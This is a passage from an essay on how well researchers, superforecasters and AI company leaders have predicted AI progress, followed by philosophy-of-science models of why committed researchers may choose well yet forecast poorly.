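Ten times as much computing therefore lowers the loss by 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by 29%. These gains are small for so much extra computing, but they were very regular, so someone planning a large model could estimate its loss in advance from much smaller models.

The curve of loss against computing power was a better basis for forecasting than anything the founders of AI had, because other people could check it. But it contains no dates, and it doesn't show what a model with a given loss will be able to do. The believers expected useful abilities to keep appearing as the loss fell, and they expected somebody to pay for the computers.

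For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues asked language technology researchers whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% thought so, though the respondents had guessed that 47% would. The scaling believers were evidently a vocal minority, so someone listening to the field would have overestimated how common their view was, much as a reader of Simon and Minsky would have in 1967.

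The minority had its own companies, however. OpenAI, founded in 2015 with Hinton's former student Sutskever as research director, made its GPT models larger and larger. GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than 100 times as many adjustable weights as GPT-2. In 2021 Kaplan, Dario Amodei and several others left OpenAI to found Anthropic. DeepMind's founders focused more on machines that learn by trial and error, but they too had announced general AI as their goal. Someone who thought human-level AI was a century away had little reason to apply to any of the three, so the entry filter was probably about as strong there as in the early laboratories.

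Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get better results from the same amount of computing, has dominated recent gains. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵. If those are right, most of the 2026 models used less than five times as much computing as GPT-4, and on the 2020 curve a fivefold increase lowers the loss by only 8%.

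The believers in scaling were right that large networks would keep improving, but new methods contributed more to that improvement than the simplest version of their belief implied. The effects of scale and new methods are hard to separate, because researchers need a lot of computing to find out which methods work. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The role of new methods might partly support LeCun, who split from Hinton and Bengio partly over how far language models can go, though most of these methods have been used to improve language models.

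### What ordinary AI researchers expected

The largest surveys include many researchers besides the believers. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading conferences, according to its *FAQ*. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reused almost all the earlier questions, so the answers are comparable over time. Most of these researchers work on specific technical problems, which they can do without having an opinion about human-level AI.

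The surveys set a much stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom did. They asked respondents to imagine unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2061. By the 2022 survey, the date had moved only to 2060, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that a year later, in a survey of 2,778 researchers, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier.

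ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and researchers' expected wait fell from 38 years to 24, even though it was built with methods their own field had published. This suggests that many had not thought hard about the question before, or had not believed what the scaling curves implied.

The same people were also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. Sarma and colleagues add that different ways of asking about the same goal can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

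Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the dates also depend on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then combines thousands of curves into one, and both steps require judgement. If half the respondents were sure of 2035 and the other half of 2100, any single combined date would describe nobody's opinion. A shift of 13 years between surveys is probably real, but a difference of three or four years between two groups may come from the method.

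Forecasts of narrower milestones are easier to score. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave several of them at least a 50% chance by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and downloading a language model and training it further without help. AI agents were doing work of this kind by 2026. AI progressed much faster in mathematics than the respondents expected. They put theorems fit for the top mathematics journals 22 years away, and the solution of a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven in 2000.

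In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a Millennium Prize Problem. A proof found with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. That took just under two years instead of about thirty, so the forecast was too long by a factor of about 15. This was a larger proportional error than Simon's forecast for the chess championship, even though these researchers worked in a well-established field with thousands of members.

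### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on general questions, usually with no special training in the subject at hand. They are a good comparison group because they have little reason to join or avoid a question about AI on account of what they already believe. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants first made their own forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

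Four of the answers concerned tests of AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
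| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off each time. If the four results were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four had the same cause, the rapid improvement of large language models. If we count them as one event, the experts' advantage falls to about threefold.

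Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The specialists were more optimistic in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists.

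Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, so it might do worse on other questions.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a later project by the same institute, collected forecasts from 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and gave it a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, but only about a 10% chance by 2027. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so expertise in AI made almost no difference to forecasts of the event that turned out to be the biggest surprise. Most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than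 the heads of AI companies were predicting.

### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared such forecasts with what happened in the following 18 months. He started with an article he had published in March 2025 and the forecasts he had made for the expert panel that August, then added surveys, superforecasts and company leaders' statements. By his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

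| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in skilled people's working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
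| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, but they were higher than most people's, so the typical panel member missed by more. He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Progress had been steady on a scale where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been thinking of the second step as 10% to 12%.

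His scoring is informal. He chose the questions, and most of them concern tests with definite right answers, where AI has improved fastest. He also belongs to one of the groups he is judging, since he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He is, however, frank about his misses. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too optimistic.

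Most forecasters got one thing right. They expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

### What company leaders said

Todd gives the least evidence for company leaders, the group that comes out best. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. By that rule, the actual wait was one to three times the predicted one, compared with two to seven times in the founders' table. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the advances in mathematics. Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, called it "pure fantasy".

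A less flattering count appears in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that by August 2026 had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed. One was Hinton's about radiologists, and the other three came from company leaders:

- Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. It wasn't.
- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen across the software industry in the time he gave, though AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.
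- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. Agents were in use by December, but few companies' output had changed much.

The site logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which are more extreme than typical ones, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general. Its verdicts are also rough, since Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce. The one success was a bet by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He deserves credit for putting the probability at 16% or more when the other side of the bet said 8%, but he did not predict that it would happen.

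Musk's record, at least, looks worse over a period longer than Todd's 18 months, which leave out forecasts like the one he made in 2019. He said then that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. The company carried its first taxi passengers in 2025, in a handful of cars with a safety monitor on board.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a reason why leaders might forecast AI's effects on work less accurately than they forecast the models themselves. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. The record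 so far fits their argument quite well. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, AI beat the forecasts by years, while the share of work done with its help beat them by only a couple of percentage points. Radiology followed the same pattern after 2016. But organisations may just need more time to use abilities that AI acquired in the past year, and the effects could then come quickly.

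### Why the committed did better

Inside information is the obvious explanation for the company leaders' results. They see models months before anyone else, which must help them forecast the next six months. The value of such information became clear in November 2026, when METR used internal data to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) immediately changed their forecasts of when AI will be good enough for a company to prefer it to all its human researchers. The most hopeful of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They all now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work.

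But insiders are often surprised too. Stephanie Chan was one of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow automated AI development. She wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months "no matter how often I update my predictions". Inside information also can't explain why the experts in the 2022 tournament did better than the superforecasters on questions about public tests, since few of those experts worked where they could have seen unreleased models. It is an even weaker explanation for Legg's forecast, which he made before the methods that now matter existed.

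Company leaders also have a financial interest in high expectations, which attract investors and staff. This should push their forecasts towards early dates, and it may explain part of their small error in that direction. But hopeful forecasters with no AI company to promote have made a similar error, which suggests that the financial interest isn't needed to explain it. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At those speeds, progress expected in 12 months takes 16 to 18, which is well within the range that Todd gives for company leaders. The scenario also underestimated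 revenue. It projected $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

The leaders also influence the outcome. When the head of an AI company predicts that AI will soon write most code, the prediction is partly a plan, because the company can hire people, buy computers and train models to make it happen. Sarma and colleagues count this influence among the problems of forecasting AI. It also fits the pattern of the leaders' successes, since companies have much more control over how well their models do on a programming test than over whether a bank reorganises its staff around them. Superforecasters and academic researchers had no such influence, but they could have allowed for it by noticing how much money the companies were raising, so it doesn't excuse them for expecting so little.

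Luck is the hardest explanation to rule out. When progress is fast, anyone who leans towards early dates will look wise, whatever their reasons. The same lean produced bad forecasts on the climate questions, where change was slower, and even within AI, as with Musk's taxis. Todd's ranking depends heavily on the continuation of the faster trend that began in 2024. If progress had fallen back to its earlier rate, the company leaders would have been badly wrong and the superforecasters would have looked sensible. In early 2025, Todd thought either outcome was possible.

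Some of the believers had reason to expect the trend to continue, because the curves of 2020 were regular and money was available to follow them further. This is evidence against pure luck, but new methods played a growing part, so the trend lasted for somewhat different reasons from the ones they had given.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it 99% against the experts' 91% and will gain almost nothing on them.

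## Can conviction be good for research and bad for forecasting?

Forecasters in a tournament score well only if their probabilities fit what happens. When researchers choose what to work on, the size of a possible success matters as well as its chance. Someone can therefore be right to spend twenty years on an approach that will probably fail, but wrong to predict that it will succeed.

### A good choice that usually fails

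Suppose a researcher can choose between a project with a 60% chance of a result worth 10 and another with a 10% chance of a result worth 100. On average, the safer project yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the riskier one yields 0.1 × 100 = 10. The riskier project is the better choice as long as its chance of success is above 6%, so a researcher has good reason to work on it even if they expect it to fail nine times out of ten.

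Persistence is therefore weak evidence of how likely people think success is. A researcher who kept working on neural networks in 1998 might have been almost certain they would work, or might have thought them unlikely to work but enormously valuable if they did.

Mistaken confidence can also be harmless in research. Suppose the long shot's true chance is 10%, but an enthusiast thinks it is 60%. A colleague who knows the true chance would also pick the long shot, so the enthusiast's error matters only when they make forecasts. A common scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The colleague's average penalty is 0.09, while the enthusiast's is 0.34, almost four times as large.

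Confidence may even lead to better choices, because cautious people turn down good gambles. Someone who tries five long shots in a career, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 59% chance of never succeeding, and may prefer safe projects for that reason alone. A field that supports a hundred such long shots is almost certain to see some succeed. It therefore needs more of them than prudent people will take on, and enthusiasts who think the 10% chance is 60% are willing to try.

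### Why everyone shouldn't work on the best approach

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more likely to give the answer, so every chemist uses them, and they still have not found the structure. Each chemist chose rationally, but the community would have done better if some of them had built models.

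The reason is that extra people help less and less. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, and that *n* people working on an approach give it these chances of success:

- Approach A: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20))
- Approach B: 0.2 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

The first twenty people on A give it a 38% chance. The last twenty only raise its chance from 58.9% to 59.6%. If those last twenty work on B instead, they give B a 12.6% chance. Assuming that the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

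0.589 + 0.411 × 0.126 = 0.641.

| People on A | People on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.641 |
| 68 | 32 | 0.580 | 0.160 | 0.647 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.551 | 0.184 | 0.633 |

The best split is 68 to 32, and even an equal split is better than unanimity. Kitcher used curves of this shape but assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods could not both succeed. Under that assumption, diversity is more valuable and the best split is 61 to 39.

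The argument only works for a fairly large field. If there were just 20 researchers, each would still add a lot to A's chance of success, so they should all work on A. B also needs a reasonable chance of success, though the field loses little if it overestimates that chance. If B's supporters are badly deluded and the 0.2 in B's formula should be 0.02, moving 20 people to B lowers the overall chance of success from 59.6% to 59.4%. If 0.2 is right, the move raises the overall chance by 4.5 percentage points.

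Kitcher gave one example of each kind. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, after nearly all chemists had rejected it. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent. Priestley was wrong and du Toit was right, but Kitcher thought science benefited from the persistence of both, so his argument doesn't rest only on people who turned out to be right.

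### Ambition

Kitcher suggested that ambition could draw people to B even when everybody knows that A is better. Suppose that solving the problem brings a prize, and that everyone in the successful group is equally likely to win it. While all 100 researchers work on A, each has about a 0.6% chance of the prize, but the first to switch to B has a 0.98% chance. If we ignore the possibility that both approaches succeed, people gain by switching until 85 are on A and 15 on B. The chance that somebody solves the problem is then 63.5%, close to the best possible.

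All 100 researchers could agree throughout that A is three times as promising as B, so ambition can lead a minority to work on B without distorting anybody's forecasts.

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) applied similar reasoning to the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery of the same thing brings society little extra benefit, so it makes sense to give it little credit. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) explains that this custom draws more people to the promising programmes than a scheme that rewarded every programme for its expected value would, while still leaving some people to work on the others.

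The incentive can fail, and Strevens's later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how one programme might end up with far too many researchers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), simulated scientists also stop dividing the work in the best way when they have limited information about each other's projects. Romero objects that credit goes to the first to publish, whether or not the result holds up. He cites a project that replicated only about 39% of a set of psychology findings, and a biotechnology company that replicated only 11% of 53 landmark cancer studies. If researchers rarely check each other's results, the field has poorer evidence about which approaches work.

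### Stubbornness

Stubborn belief can also help a minority persist. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2010 with a computer model in which a few simulated scientists choose between two methods whose success rates differ by only one in a thousand. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they think is better. They then revise their estimates from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The group succeeds if all its members have settled on the better method after 10,000 rounds.

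The danger is that once everyone has dropped a method, nobody learns more about it. In the model, a scientist's starting opinion works like a number of imaginary past trials. Suppose two scientists both start by thinking the better method succeeds half the time, one as if from 4 past trials and the other as if from 4,000. They then see an unlucky round of 470 successes in 1,000 trials. The first scientist's estimate drops to 47.0%, the second's only to 49.4%. If both estimate the other method's success rate at 49%, the first scientist abandons the better method and the second keeps using it. A few more rounds will probably show both of them that the bad result was a fluke.

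When Zollman gave the scientists weak starting opinions, groups in which everyone saw all the results were the least reliable, because one run of bad luck could mislead everybody. When he gave them very stubborn opinions, these well-informed groups became the most reliable. But if scientists were both stubborn and poorly informed, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

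His real-life example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a doctor who had examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients reported that bacteria could not live in the stomach, but his stain showed the relevant kind poorly. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958 anyway, and the authorities eventually fined him for it. In 2005 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that a bacterium is the main cause.

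Later work has narrowed Zollman's result about communication. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports simulations with many other settings. In groups of ten, when the worse method succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 51%, limiting communication raised the groups' chance of reaching the right answer by less than two percentage points. When the better method succeeded 52.5% of the time, it didn't help at all. In groups of 100, with the methods as close as in Zollman's version, scientists who saw all the results reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Those who heard from only two neighbours always reached it, but took 1,977 rounds. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2018) reports that changing several of Zollman's simplifying assumptions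 gave very different results under different conditions.

The need for temporary disagreement has held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues found it in all the models they discussed, and they recommend stubborn or exploratory scientists over restricting communication. Exploratory scientists sometimes try a method that they don't think is the best, which keeps it in use without their overrating it. In simulations for *Better than Best*, groups whose members each copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists other sources of useful disagreement, including habit, sparse social networks and errors in passing on information, so stubborn belief is only one way to keep people in a field working on different things.

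Zollman's model also omits the growth of computers and datasets, which mattered most for neural networks. Its methods have fixed success rates, so a stubborn scientist only has to wait for bad luck to even out. Repeating the trials of 1995 would not have shown what networks could do with more computing power and data. A failing approach may improve as these grow, which gives a field another reason to keep somebody working on it, but believers can also use that possibility to excuse failure indefinitely.

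Stubbornness in a small minority can protect a neglected approach, but it can eliminate that approach if the stubborn people are the ones who do the hiring. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) showed that if tenured scientists favour candidates who share their beliefs, a field may never settle on the right theory.

### The cost in accuracy

The scientist with 4,000 imaginary trials would be just as slow to give up a method that really was worse. Suppose two researchers both start by giving an approach an 80% chance of being right, and a year without success is twice as likely if the approach is wrong as if it is right. After six such years, a researcher who gives this evidence its full weight puts the chance at 6%, while one who gives it a quarter of that weight still puts it at 59%. About one in 17 approaches with this record will eventually work. The second researcher is more likely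 to still be working on an approach when it succeeds, but would have predicted ten successes out of the 17.

The starting figure is likely to be too high as well, since people in Van den Steen's model tend to choose whatever they overrate.

A simulation by the philosopher Igor Douven shows a related drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared simulated scientists who considered their colleagues' opinions with others who relied only on their own data. When the data contained many errors, the independent scientists soon got moderately close to the truth but then stopped improving. The ones who listened to colleagues took longer but ended up closer.

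The best evidence about real forecasters comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. Roughly 15% of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not. Tetlock used a questionnaire to separate "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust all of them a little. The hedgehogs were less accurate, especially on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. How they reasoned with their big idea affected their accuracy much more than whether it was left-wing or right-wing.

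Hedgehogs were also slower to change their minds when events went against them, and made more excuses. One excuse Tetlock recorded was that the prediction was right but the timing was off. Simon defended his chess prediction this way, as Hinton did his prediction about radiologists. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described the best forecasters in a later tournament with thousands of volunteers. They reported that a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving one's methods predicted who would become a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence did.

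Tetlock's experts were mostly predicting wars, elections and economic growth, so his findings may not fully apply to technology. He also acknowledged that hedgehogs' bold forecasts sometimes caught large changes that foxes missed, though they also produced more false alarms. That fits the recent record in AI, where a large change occurred and the committed forecasters did better than the superforecasters. This record doesn't show that they would do better over a mixture of fast and slow decades.

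### Can belief make a prediction come true?

A believer might object that research forecasts are unlike weather forecasts, because the forecaster can affect the outcome. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because customers believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. In a happier case from technology, Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chip companies later planned their work to keep up with his trend.

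In the example with 100 researchers, if enthusiasm brings 20 people to approach B, its chance of success rises from zero to 12.6%. Bringing all 100 would raise it only to 19.9%, so an enthusiast's prediction of 60% would be too high however many people it inspired. A good forecaster would account for the 20 people the enthusiasm brings and predict 12.6%.

Belief helps most when an approach already works and mainly needs more money or effort. The heads of AI companies are in roughly this position when they predict what their own next models will do. Belief helps less when nobody knows how to solve the problem. The founders of AI led the field's main laboratories, and Japan's Fifth Generation project had a government budget and a hand-picked staff, but neither group could make its larger predictions come true.

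An overconfident forecast can also delay the result it predicts. If funders expect a result in ten years but the work needs thirty, they may leave after ten and move their money to another approach.

### Working on something you expect to fail

Perhaps researchers can avoid the conflict by acting boldly and keeping their probabilities modest. Kitcher considered this possibility, since people can pursue a theory without believing it. He pointed out that people who care only about having true beliefs themselves have little reason to develop a theory they think is probably false. Developing it becomes reasonable when they want their community to find the truth and see that somebody has to check. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, a web forum post, objects that scientists who want the truth would explore rival theories anyway. This seems right when the evidence is nearly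 even, as in Kitcher's example of two chemical theories at 51% and 49%. It seems less plausible when a theory has a 5% chance of being true and pursuing it could take up most of a career.

Some people have worked on AI without expecting it to succeed soon. Many of the computer scientists in Michie's poll worked in or near the field even though they expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, and Roger Schank urged students to join him in pursuing goals that he thought might take as long.

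People who are modest about whether something will work can still be overconfident about when. Elon Musk has said that when he started his rocket company, SpaceX, he gave it less than a 10% chance of success. He said this after it had succeeded, when low odds would make the success look more impressive, so his figure may be too low. But even if he did give it those odds, he went on to promise a million driverless taxis for 2020.

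Researchers also need funding, and applicants who write that their project has a 10% chance of working must compete with others who sound certain, even if theirs is the better bet. Patrick Winston complained that scarce money had locked AI researchers into exaggeration, which suggests that some of them gave in to this pressure. Their public forecasts may therefore be more confident than their private ones, and outsiders can't easily tell believers from researchers who know the odds are long but need a grant.

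One way to find out is to ask the researcher how far the chance of success would have to fall before they would stop. For the long shot in the first example, the answer is 6%. Somebody who can name such a number, and say what evidence would lower their estimate to it, may also be worth asking for a forecast. If no evidence would make them stop, we can learn nothing about the odds from the fact that they are still working.
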